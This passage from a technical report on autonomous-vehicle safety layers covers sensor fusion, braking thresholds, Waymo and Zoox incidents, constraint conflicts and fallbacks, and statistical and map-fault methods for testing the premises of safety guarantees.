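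The alarm also missed 62% of the frames in which a collision was less than a second away. This figure overstates the danger, because a robot that reacts to the first alarm no longer needs the later ones. Dropping the classes still left errors, most of which came from poor estimates of distance and motion.

### Combining separate sensors

The gain from a second sensor depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose each sensor misses one solid object in 1,000 and raises a false alarm for one harmless object in 1,000, and all the errors are independent:

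| The car brakes if | Missed solid objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| the only sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| either of two does | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| both of two do | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| at least two of three do | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

Braking when either system reports an obstacle misses the fewest obstacles but doubles the false alarms. Requiring both reports has the opposite effect. The majority vote that Nistér and colleagues suggest reduces both kinds of error, but it requires a third sensor system and, like a pair, is less effective when errors share a cause.

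*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that brakes only when radar finds a possible obstacle and a camera check confirms that something is there. The camera check doesn't have to identify the object. The system braked in all 33 sessions with a staged threat, but zero misses in 33 trials is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of almost 9%. It also braked in all three sessions without a threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, but they show that a second sensor doesn't prevent false alarms if its own threshold is set low.

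In another 33 sessions of ordinary driving, the system braked in 29, and a manual review found a real obstacle in the car's path each time. The developers could raise the camera's threshold to reduce false triggers, but they expect it would then miss more obstacles.

Some separate sensors cover only a narrow set of cases. Zoox recalled its software in May 2025 because a car that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying next to it and drive off. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a parallel system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. That system can help if the car has just hit the person, but not if the person fell beside a parked car.

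### Cautious thresholds

Developers can also keep the classifier and lower the score at which the car reacts. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 objects a day that might be harmless, of which ten are solid:

| Threshold | Solid objects missed | Harmless objects braked for | Misses a day | Needless stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Cautious | 1% | 20% | 0.1 | 198 |

The cautious threshold prevents 0.9 misses a day and adds 188 needless stops, or about 209 for each miss it prevents. If every miss led to a collision, and more than one in 209 needless stops caused a comparable rear-end collision, the cautious threshold would make the fleet less safe.

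The percentages in the table are invented, but some experiments have produced worse ones. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an entry to a simulated driving challenge, the first version of a braking rule reacted at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also braked in 29 of 46 sampled runs in which nothing was wrong. Most of these false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb. The rectangle that the detector drew round a parked car was wider than the car when seen from an angle, and its lower corners extended into the planned path.

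The classifier can be right in such a case, since a parked car is a solid object. The error is in the parked car's position, so engineers can fix it by correcting the rectangles without making the rule less cautious. The challenge's scoring understated the harm because it didn't treat a collision from behind as the self-driving car's fault.

Developers who raise a detector's confidence threshold to reduce false alarms accept more misses. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector for barriers, cones and warning panels with false-positive rates of up to 6% for some classes. The developers required more confidence before it reported an object, so that the car would not brake inappropriately. The detector then found about 75% of barriers, down from about 90%, so it missed about two and a half times as many.

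Waiting for several detections in a row reduces false alarms with less effect on misses. *LSRE* (2025) tests a learned warning module on 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator. Without a filter, 8.29% of frames were false alarms, or about two and a half minutes of the drive. A filter that required the signal to persist cut this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. But the wait lengthens the car's stopping distance.

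A threshold that works in one operating domain may also fail in another. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) describes a monitor meant to predict when road users' intentions will conflict. In just under six minutes of recorded town driving, changes to the monitor reduced its false triggers from nine to two. In eight minutes of unfamiliar highway recordings, false triggers fell from 203 to 60, which is still 7.5 a minute. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the town recordings had fewer frames per second, which makes triggers less likely. But the difference is large enough that developers should measure false triggers again before they move a car onto a new kind of road.

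### The danger of needless braking

Needless braking has injured people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) records four collisions that hard braking by Zoox's driving software contributed to. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. The investigation covered a small fleet of 258 vehicles.

Both crashes that led to the investigation involved motorcycles. In Las Vegas, according to Zoox, a test car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a car wrongly predicted that it would collide with a motorcyclist riding between lanes, and its braking led to a collision. Zoox initially argued that neither fault was a safety defect because the severity was low and the situations were rare, but it recalled the software in March 2025 in light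 of NHTSA's position.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a motorcycle is following the car and both are travelling at 15 metres per second. The rider reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rider needs a gap of almost 20 metres to avoid a collision. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a gap of 3 metres is enough.

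How long the false alarm lasts also matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measuring perception errors by the braking they require instead of counting them. In one example, a phantom object that lasted 24 frames required only 1.46 metres per second squared of braking. At two frames a second, that braking would last 12 seconds and slow the car by 17.5 metres per second, enough to stop a car in town traffic.

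A layer can therefore brake gently and early for an uncertain object, and brake hard only if the sensors confirm the object or the car reaches the last point at which it can still stop. At that point the layer must brake hard even if the object is still uncertain. Otherwise the car may slow down but still drive into the hazard, as happened in the flood.

### Too little and too much caution about water

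Waymo's cars made both kinds of error after the flood recall. In early May 2026, one blocked a lane in Austin because of water on the road, though witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that human drivers in the next lane got through easily. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company issued a software update and that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars stopped at flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked junctions, and Waymo paused its service there until the weather improved.

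These events took place in different cities and probably under different software versions, so they don't show that one threshold caused them all. But moving a threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the car needs better information about water depth.

A stored map could help the car estimate the depth of floodwater. The map records the height of the road surface, and the car can detect where the water begins. If the water's edge lies at a mapped height of 12.4 metres and the road ahead dips to 11.9, the water is about 50 centimetres deep at the lowest point. Fixed code could forbid the car to enter water deeper than, say, 15 centimetres. The calculation assumes that the water is level and that the flood hasn't washed the road away. It also depends on a trained model to find the water's edge, but an error of a few centimetres in height would matter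 much less than confusing a puddle with a flood.

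## When no permitted motion remains

A planner that discards every forbidden motion may have nothing left to choose from. Each limit by itself usually leaves plenty of motions, but the permitted set contains only those that satisfy all the limits together:

P(s) = P₁(s) ∩ P₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Pₙ(s)

where Pᵢ(s) is the set of motions that satisfy limit i. If one limit requires braking at 5 metres per second squared or more and another forbids braking at more than 4, each leaves some motions, yet P(s) is empty.

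While the premises of the induction argument hold, at least one motion is always permitted, because the last approved fallback remains available. If the set of permitted motions is empty, a premise has failed, and the layer needs a response for that case too.

### How the set becomes empty

Another driver can leave the car with no permitted motion by breaking a rule. Suppose the layer requires a gap of 34 metres and a driver cuts in 12 metres ahead. No motion can restore 22 metres at once, so every motion breaks the limit. Engineers can avoid this by writing the limit as a required response, such as braking, as RSS does, because the car can nearly always brake. But rewording the limit doesn't prevent a collision if the driver cuts in too close for even full braking to avoid it.

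Two limits can also conflict. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped between the barrier arm of a level crossing and the tracks. According to BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026), Waymo said the lights had just started to flash, and the car could not stop before the arm without risking being hit from behind.

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and is 30 metres from the arm of a level crossing when the lights start. The nearest rail is 8 metres past the arm. The car reacts after half a second, and a braking limit of 4 metres per second squared protects the traffic behind it.

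| Response | Result | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | stops 5.6 m past the arm, 2.4 m before the rail | no stopping between arm and track |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | stops at the arm | braking limit |
| Continue at 15 m/s | clears the track after about 3 seconds | no entry while the lights flash |

The best choice depends on how close the following traffic is and how soon the train will arrive. Engineers can remove some of these conflicts by adding an exception to the rule. Drivers may continue through an amber traffic light if they are too close to stop safely, and a crossing rule could allow the same for a car within 35.6 metres of the arm, provided that the train is still far enough away.

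Waymo said its car stopped more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and was in no danger. Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* cites Texas guidance to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 metres) from the nearest rail, so the car may have stopped about two metres too close. Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more testing.

A false hazard, like a real one, can leave the car with no permitted motion. If the perception system wrongly detects a wall across the lane 20 metres ahead of a car that needs 60 metres to stop, every trajectory in that lane appears to end in a collision. A false detection that overlaps the car's own outline is worse, because even standing still then fails the check.

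A ban on a region also leaves no permitted motion for a car already inside it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger describes a car that sped up in a construction zone before eventually leaving the freeway. The layer needs a separate rule for this case, such as leaving at low speed by the nearest open exit.

### Stopping

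Braking to a stop is the usual fallback. It does little harm on a quiet street but can be deadly in a motorway lane. A driver who approaches the stopped car at 30 metres per second, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 105 metres to stop. If a van hides the stopped car until the driver is 50 metres away from it, the driver hits the car at about 92 km/h.

On a motorway, a better fallback is to stop on the shoulder. Stopping from 30 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared takes 150 metres, so the layer has to find a clear path of that length and an empty stretch of shoulder. A vehicle stopped on the shoulder is still at some risk. A driverless lorry has nobody on board to put out warning triangles. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports a federal exemption that lets such lorries use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead.

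On a level crossing, stopping may be the worst option. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* reports that a Waymo car stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego in November 2026, apparently after a wrong turn. When the barriers came down, the car reversed through one of them to clear the tracks before the train arrived. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) dates the incident to Monday 16 November, a day earlier than Asianet Newsable does, and reports that the transit agency is investigating. Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about it.

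The stored map can help prevent such stops. Engineers can mark each crossing as a no-stopping area, and the layer can then accept a motion only if its fallback ends before the crossing or completely past it. A five-metre car behind a queue would wait until it had more than five metres of free road on the far side.

This precaution fails if the map lacks the track. WSOC-TV's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* describes a Waymo car in Phoenix that stopped on light-rail tracks with a train approaching. The passenger got out, and the car then drove along the tracks. The city had added the line within the past year and the area was under construction, so an outdated map may have been the cause, although the report doesn't establish this.

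### Relaxing the least important limit

If the rules are ranked, the layer can loosen the lowest-ranked limit first and work upwards until a motion becomes permitted. On a motorway, it might let the car cross a solid line onto the shoulder rather than stop in a live lane. In San Diego, reversing through the barrier broke a limit against hitting objects but was much better than staying in front of a train.

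A hard ban on driving into any solid object would have kept the San Diego car on the tracks. The layer would have to rank that ban below avoiding a train, and use a classifier to tell a light barrier arm from a wall.

The layer should also check that the permitted set is empty. A planner that tests 50 trajectories and rejects them all may have missed a permitted one. If the layer has to relax a limit, it should restore that limit as soon as possible.

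Relaxing the collision limit is a poor response to a suspected false hazard. The safety layer can't tell whether a wall is real from the fact that it blocks every path, and if the wall is real, the looser limit would let the car drive into it.

### Handing over to remote staff

A person looking at the camera images may quickly recognise a false hazard. In the WSOC-TV report, Andrew Maynard, a professor who studies emerging technology, says Waymo has a team that can drive a car off the tracks manually or send it instructions to drive itself off.

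Remote help is useful mainly once the car has reached a place where it can wait safely, because staff need time to connect, understand the scene and respond. If this takes 30 seconds, help would come too late for a car stopped on a level crossing where the train arrives 20 seconds after the lights start. In a motorway lane with one vehicle every two seconds, a car waiting 30 seconds would force about 15 drivers to avoid it.

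Many cars may also need help at once. During a power outage in December 2025, Waymo's cars halted in San Francisco traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). If 200 cars stop together and 20 staff each help one car at a time, taking two minutes per car, the last cars wait 18 minutes for help.

Sometimes remote help isn't enough. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* describes two Waymo cars that froze after hitting each other on a dead-end street. A third stopped to wait for them, and the three blocked the street until an employee arrived. Waiting was reasonable for the third car, but it could not resolve the blockage.

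### The Munich safety layer

Wang, at the Technical University of Munich, built relaxation into the control-barrier layer described earlier. For the vehicle ahead, the barrier function h is the actual gap minus the safe gap, so it becomes negative when another driver cuts in too close. The layer then sets γ to 1/Δt in the condition ḣ ≥ −γh, which requires the car to restore the safe gap within one time step.

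With the 0.04-second steps of Wang's data, γ is 25 per second. If the gap is 5 metres too short, h would have to rise at 125 metres per second, which no car can achieve. The layer therefore relaxes two things. It reduces the limit for the vehicle behind from a full safe distance to merely avoiding a collision, and it lowers γ by solving

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² + ½(1/Δt − γ)²

where u₀ is the policy's proposed command and u the command that the car executes. The second term favours a quick return to the safe gap. The first favours the policy's proposal, so a bad proposal could in principle slow the recovery. But γ can't fall below zero, which prevents the layer from choosing a command that would make the gap even less safe under its model.

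Wang trained the policy on 3,000 forty-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, keeping 30% of them for testing. In each scene, the policy took the place of one recorded vehicle. The policy had no accidents while it was learning behind the layer, whereas without the layer about 5% of runs still ended in a collision after training had converged. Wang also tested the policies in a traffic simulator where other vehicles react:

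| Test | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, no layer | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| Recorded traffic, with layer | 0% | 0% | 93.22% |
| Recorded traffic, layer removed after training | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| Reactive traffic, no layer | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.01% |
| Reactive traffic, with layer | 0% | 0% | 68.78% |

Wang concludes that the policy reached its goal as often with the layer as without it, which fits the results in recorded traffic. In reactive traffic, the layer prevented all collisions but reduced arrivals at the goal by 19 percentage points.

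Another drawback, shown in the third row, is that the policy trained behind the layer drove much worse without it than a policy trained with no layer, because it had never experienced a dangerous situation. It would be a poor backup if a premise failed. Wang reduced this problem by penalising the policy during training whenever the layer corrected it. That version collided in 4.33% of the recorded scenes with the layer removed, and reached its goal in 82.42% of the reactive scenes with the layer on.

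### A drone that stops at a bend

A vehicle can get stuck even when some motions are still permitted. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) flew a simulated drone through narrow mazes. The learned policy used lidar readings and the next waypoint to propose an acceleration. A safety layer then calculated an ellipse of permitted accelerations from the map and the drone's state, and moved any proposal outside the ellipse to a nearby point inside it.

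They compared policies trained with the layer in place and policies that received it only afterwards. The figures are arrivals in 108 flights:

| Training examples | Trained with the layer | Layer added after training | Trained and flown without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| about 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

None of these flights touched a wall, and those that didn't reach the goal ran out of time. In 1,296 flights through 72 other mazes, the policy trained on 10,000 examples hit a wall 18 times without the layer. Adding the layer prevented all 18 contacts, but fewer flights reached the goal overall.

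In one flight, the layer stopped the drone at a bend. The lidar scan and the waypoint then stayed the same, so the policy kept producing the same acceleration command and the layer kept reducing it to zero. The permitted set still contained a way forward. From the same position, a policy trained with the layer produced a command with a similar forward acceleration but a different sideways one, and the drone could still move after the layer corrected it. A planner could detect such a stall from the lack of progress and try another permitted motion.

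Joint training helped only with the smallest data set, and the evidence for that is weaker than it would be from 108 independent flights. Each policy flew each maze from six starting points, and every arrival count is a multiple of six, so flights in the same maze probably succeeded or failed together. The comparison may therefore be closer to success in 17 of 18 mazes against 10 of 18.

The guarantee also covers only the motion the drone's model predicts. In a separate test with wind gusts, some flights left their mapped free-space cell even though every command was permitted.

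### Whether the policy can drive on

Most safety filters check whether the next action is dangerous. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) argue that this neglects whether the policy can continue safely from the state the intervention leaves the car in. For example, a stop in a motorway lane might pass every collision check for the next few seconds, but a policy trained mostly on moving traffic may not have learned how to pull away again.

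They define two sets of states for a policy π:

- **The feasible set:** from these states, π stays safe indefinitely.
- **The recoverable set:** from these states, π would eventually become unsafe, but some other series of actions can safely return the car to the feasible set in finite time.

One method leaves the policy unchanged in its feasible set and adds a learned correction in the recoverable set. This provably keeps the car safe as long as no disturbance pushes it outside both sets.

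In one test scene, a car slowing for a red light collided with a vehicle entering from the side when it drove without the correction. The correction intervened three times, for about two seconds in total, and sped the car up so that it passed the other vehicle with 53 centimetres to spare. Removing either of the first two interventions led to a collision. A fallback that could only brake could not have avoided the collision this way. However, the safety measure counted only collisions and departures from the drivable area, not running red lights.

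Guan and Li tested 1,708 simulated scenes based on recorded city driving. The method repaired 117 of the 244 scenes in which the original policy was unsafe, and kept 1,451 of the other 1,464 safe. The number of unsafe scenes therefore fell by 43%, from 244 to 140. Ordinary retraining with reinforcement learning repaired 45.5% of the unsafe scenes but kept only 59.5% of the safe ones safe.

The proof assumes exact knowledge of both sets, but the tests used neural networks to estimate them and to determine when to intervene, so the tested method is not a hard limit. A constraint layer could still use the idea without weakening its bound. Fixed code would first find the fallbacks that pass every check, then use a learned estimate to select the one from which the policy is most likely to continue driving.

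### Should the fallback learn from data?

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) object that fixed fallback rules take a lot of expert work, don't improve with new driving data and often make a car too cautious. They instead adjust the policy itself while the car drives.

The policy in their main experiment scores 8,192 possible trajectories. Centaur takes 100 of these and groups them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It adds up the scores in each group and divides by the total to get a share pₐ for each direction. The policy's uncertainty is then

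H = −Σ pₐ ln pₐ

which is zero if one direction has the whole score and about 1.61 if all five have equal shares. Centaur makes one small change to the policy's weights to reduce H, using the average gradient from four recent moments.

Sima and colleagues compared this with a fallback layer on recorded scenes, scoring each four-second plan out of 100:

| | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall |
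|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 98.4 | 97.8 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| With fallback layer | 99.7 | 99.5 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| Centaur | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The fallback layer had slightly better safety scores than Centaur, but the car hardly moved. When the policy's uncertainty was above a threshold, the layer substituted one of 20 trajectories that had scored well on average, but it didn't check traffic rules or mapped hazards. Progress scores can't exceed 100, so a 76-point fall in the average means the layer intervened in at least 76% of the scenes. Vitelli and colleagues' rule-based fallback was in control for about 7.9% of their San Francisco drive.

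The comparison therefore shows the drawbacks of a badly chosen trigger more than those of fixed rules. Vitelli and colleagues also found more passive driving with their layer, so the complaint about caution still has some support. Sima and colleagues scored only the plans, without having the car drive them and respond to the results.

Centaur can't replace a hard limit, because reducing uncertainty doesn't make a choice correct. Sima and colleagues show a scene where the policy was confident in a bad trajectory and the adjustment didn't change its choice. On a harder set of 229 scenes, Centaur raised the overall score from 56.5 to 74.1. But in the 11 scenes that required yielding, for instance to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Eleven scenes are too few to establish a general weakness, but they show that an adjustment can make some behaviour worse.

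If a constraint layer adapted in this way, the motions it permits would change with the network's weights. Engineers could no longer determine before a drive which motions it would forbid, and a test would not cover later changes to the weights.

A developer can instead let the policy adapt and keep the layer fixed. Findeisen and colleagues updated partly trained policies during flight. About two thirds of the policies' proposals fell outside the permitted set, but every acceleration the drone executed satisfied the limit. The fixed rules can also improve with data, though more slowly. If recordings show that a layer often brakes needlessly, engineers can revise the rule, check the proof again and install the new version, which stays fixed until the next revision.

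## Testing the premises of the guarantee

Engineers who revise a rule in the constraint layer can prove that the new code enforces it for every input the code might receive. But the proof can't show that those inputs match the road. For that, they need evidence from outside the code, such as surveys, fault tests and driving records.

### What a proof of the code covers

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, did both kinds of work on a small scale. They wrote a rule-based enforcer that can replace the commands of a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning. They then ran a model checker, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every state the code can reach. For one version of the enforcer, it proved three properties:

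| Gap to the vehicle ahead | Command |
|---|---|
| no more than the RSS distance | slow down |
| more than the RSS distance by a set factor, such as 1.7 | speed up |
| anything in between | keep the agent's command |

Each property links an input to an output, and none of them is defined in terms of collisions. Suppose the RSS distance is 34 metres and the sensors report a gap of 80 metres when the real gap is 8. The enforcer speeds the car up, and all three properties still hold.

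In simulation, the agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs without the enforcer and in one of 800 with it. Two hundred of the 210 crashes came from ready-made agents whose training had rewarded collisions, so the enforcer worked well with very bad policies.

The one remaining crash came from missing information. The simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, in any lane. The car directly in front of the agent therefore didn't appear in the enforcer's input until the agent overtook a vehicle in another lane, which was too late. Under the closed-world assumption again, the enforcer does nothing when its input shows no vehicle directly ahead. Its code worked as written, but the first premise of the guarantee, that every relevant hazard appears in the layer's data, was false.

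Bombarda and colleagues report that doubling the decision rate to two per second solved the problem, since 100 runs at that rate produced no crashes. But if the crash rate had stayed at one in 50, 100 runs would still have had a 13% chance of producing no crashes. Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may remain.

Like a theorem prover, the model checker takes the definitions in the code as given. The enforcer counts the lane to the right as free if it would observe no vehicle ahead there, even if one is coming up from behind. So even with a proof that the car changes lane only when the lane is "free", the car could pull out in front of a faster one.

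### Deleting, shifting and relabelling map entries

Engineers can find out how much the layer depends on its map by putting faults in the map on purpose. A simulator keeps the accurate map, which determines what the car can hit, and gives the car a copy with one fault:

| Fault | Example | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | remove a concrete barrier | the hazard appears in the data |
| shift | move the barrier by one metre | the hazard is in the right place |
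| relabelling | change "barrier" to "painted line" | the class forbids driving into it |

The car then drives every route with the constraint layer on and off, with the same traffic each time. These invented results, in collisions per 1,000 routes, show how to read such a test:

| Map given to the car | Layer off | Layer on |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 40 | 1 |
| barrier deleted | 44 | 38 |
| barrier shifted | 42 | 12 |
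| barrier relabelled | 43 | 30 |

The layer prevents 39 collisions when the map is correct and six when the barrier is missing from the map. The first column changes a little because the policy also takes the map as input. If a row had more collisions with the layer on than off, the layer would be preventing the policy from avoiding hazards missing from the map.

Engineers should run the whole test twice, once with live detections on and once with them off, to separate the sensors' effect from the map's. They should also include a deliberately bad policy, because a good one may avoid the barrier even without the layer.

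No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test these map faults with the layer both on and off, although companies may well run such tests privately. The nearest is probably *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests a learned planner on detected traffic lights and signs after removing some, adding false ones or changing their estimated distance. However, these are live detections rather than entries in a stored map, and the test measures the robustness of the planner, not of a fixed layer.

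The same paper compares two fixed red-light rules on recorded scenes. One stops the car for any red light within 30 metres, and the other only for lights that govern the car's own lane. The first rule made the planned trajectories less accurate and raised the collision rate over longer horizons, because many of the lights applied to other lanes. A map that loses the link between a light and its lane could make a constraint layer act more like the first rule, so the test should delete these links from the map as well as solid objects.

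Other experiments inject map or position errors but measure only how accurately a model draws the map, not how often the car crashes, though they still help in choosing realistic faults. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a model that draws a detailed map from live sensor data and an ordinary navigation map. Its accuracy score was 26.6% with the right navigation map, 20.1% with one from a random place that might not be near a road, and 17.8% with one from another point on the recorded drives. A plausible wrong map evidently does more damage than an obviously wrong one, so a shifted barrier should still look like part of a real street.

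Training on some faulty maps raised that 17.8% to 24.0%, but lowered the figure for correct maps by about two points. Fixed code can't learn to give a doubtful map less weight, so engineers would have to write an explicit check for map errors.

Tests should include heading errors as well as position errors, and the errors should change gradually. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) compares three error patterns, including a ramp and smoothly varying noise, and finds that heading errors distort the map more than position errors do. It also introduces an accuracy score that accounts for distance, because the largest distortions are far from the car, where they matter less for driving. This is a reason to count collisions directly. In *D2HDMap* (2026), random position errors with a standard deviation of one metre reduced a similar accuracy score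 from 44.8 to 36.0. Such errors could cause anything from no collisions, if they affect distant lanes, to many, if they move the nearest kerb.

Some faults should also be intermittent. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) shows a case where other vehicles hide the road boundary for one frame, the car plans a straight path that could hit the kerb, and the boundary reappears in the next frame. A constraint layer might recover from a gap that short, but not from one that lasts through the last chance to brake.

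The test also has to measure progress, because a car that barely moves rarely crashes. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes software that refines a learned planner's trajectories, and reports what happened when parts of it were missing:

| Version | Collisions on 36 routes | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| full | 10 | 22 |
| without the term that rewards progress | 2 | 15 |

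Collisions rose from 10 to 17 when the software's feasibility test was removed instead, while the distance driven hardly changed. This resembles the half of the map-fault test that compares driving with the layer on and off, but without the map faults. Even if the feasibility test had no effect and the collisions were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. A map-fault test needs hundreds of routes for each fault, because with fewer it could easily miss a difference of that size.

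### What driving records can show

A fault test can estimate how often the car crashes when its map is wrong, but not how often the map is wrong. Driving records can help with that. Suppose a fleet has had n independent encounters with mapped hazards and the layer's data were right every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05,

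p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the fleet therefore needs three million encounters without a failure. Any failure raises the number:

| Failures recorded | 95% upper limit | Encounters needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |

Total miles driven are a poor measure of how often a car has met a particular hazard. By late 2025, Waymo had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and it claims more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. But if a car meets a certain kind of hazard, such as a chain across an entrance, once in 1,000 miles, 100 million miles contain only 100,000 encounters. Even a perfect record would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 33,000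 encounters.

Repeated encounters with the same object aren't independent either. If a fleet passes 500 gates 2,000 times each, it records a million passes, but a gate missing from the map is missing on all 2,000 of its passes. For map errors, n is closer to 500 than to a million, so the upper limit is 0.6%.

Reviewers also have to notice the failures. A car that passes a wall missing from its map usually doesn't hit it, so the record may look normal. If reviewers find only half of these failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. Comparing the map with a separate survey is a better way to find missing entries than waiting for crashes.

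Near misses give engineers more events to work with. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission presentation from October 2026 on early indicators of crashes. The presentation reports tests of these indicators on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an indicator like this can't detect that a car is in a closed lane if nothing is in front of it.

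### When old records stop applying

The 3/n limit assumes that future encounters resemble the recorded ones, which may not be true after a software update. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which its software flags poor driving, engineers turn the flagged events into training data, and an improved version goes to the cars after testing. At the 1,000 encounters a day in the earlier example, collecting three million would take more than eight years. If a new version is released every 60 days, each one has only 60,000 encounters, enough for an upper limit of one in 20,000.

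A release that changes only the policy doesn't change the map or the rules, so old records of map errors can remain valid, and discarding every old record would be too strict. But a new policy may choose different streets or drive closer to walls, so the car may encounter map errors that it seldom encountered under the old policy. If the release also changes perception, the records of misclassified objects need to start again. The 2025 school-bus fault, for example, appeared only after an update changed the car's predictions.

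Regulators face the same problem with model updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed at a UN meeting in October 2026 to regulate how companies manage data, models and changes, partly to avoid reapproving each model update. Requiring full approval for every release would delay fixes as well as faults. Rerunning the map-fault test for every release would be a reasonable compromise because the test runs in simulation.

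A new city brings different gates, signs and road layouts. A fleet might show a failure rate below one in a million in one city and then expand so that a tenth of its encounters take place in another. If the rate there is one in 1,000, the fleet's overall rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit it demonstrated in the first city. Seasons have a similar effect. A record from a dry summer contains few flooded roads, and snow can cover lane lines and change the shapes that lidar matches against the map.

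Engineers can reduce the number of encounters they need by combining records with fault tests:

P(collision from a missing entry) = P(entry missing) × P(collision if missing)

Suppose records show that the first factor is at most one in 100,000, and the fault test shows that the second is at most 5%. Their product is then at most one in two million. Supporting that limit with records alone would take six million encounters. Adding the fault test reduces this to 300,000, each checked against the real road. This reduction depends on the simulated faults being at least as dangerous as the real ones.

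### Restricting the operating domain

A developer can also make a premise true by keeping the car away from places where it is false. For example, a shuttle confined to one surveyed car park needs an accurate map of only that car park.

The European Union's rules for automated valet parking take this approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these vehicles to 30 km/h. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car at that speed stops in about 13 metres, so its sensors can make up for many gaps in the map. The manufacturer must also have a process for assessing planned changes to the parking area.

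The rules require the car to avoid all collisions with obstacles in its path. Their basic tests place an object behind a bend, on ramps and in a parking space. The object is the smallest vulnerable road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect. Avoiding a person-sized target is weak evidence that the car would avoid a thin chain, so the approval authority would have to use its power to request extra scenarios to test for one.

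Restriction works only if the car can tell whether it is inside the domain. This is harder for flooded roads than for freeways, because floods come and go. Waymo's narrower conditions for freeway driving failed within three days in November 2026. The valet-parking rules let a car continue if a temporary position error made it only appear to leave the domain. This avoids needless stops in garages, but engineers still need to show that such an error won't put the car too close to a wall.

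A developer could also define the domain so that failures fall outside it. If the domain were "freeways without unmapped closures", every car that entered a closed lane would be outside it, and the failure wouldn't count against the system. *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, rules this out by requiring the domain to include every foreseeable situation in which the vehicle would need to detect something and act immediately. The report does allow a vehicle to restrict its speed, manoeuvres or route when a fault or bad weather reduces what it can do, if the developer documents the permitted combinations.

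Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a national approval authority or its technical service assesses the automated driving system for a declared domain. Member states can still regulate where such vehicles operate. For valet parking, the authority also sets the pass and fail criteria.

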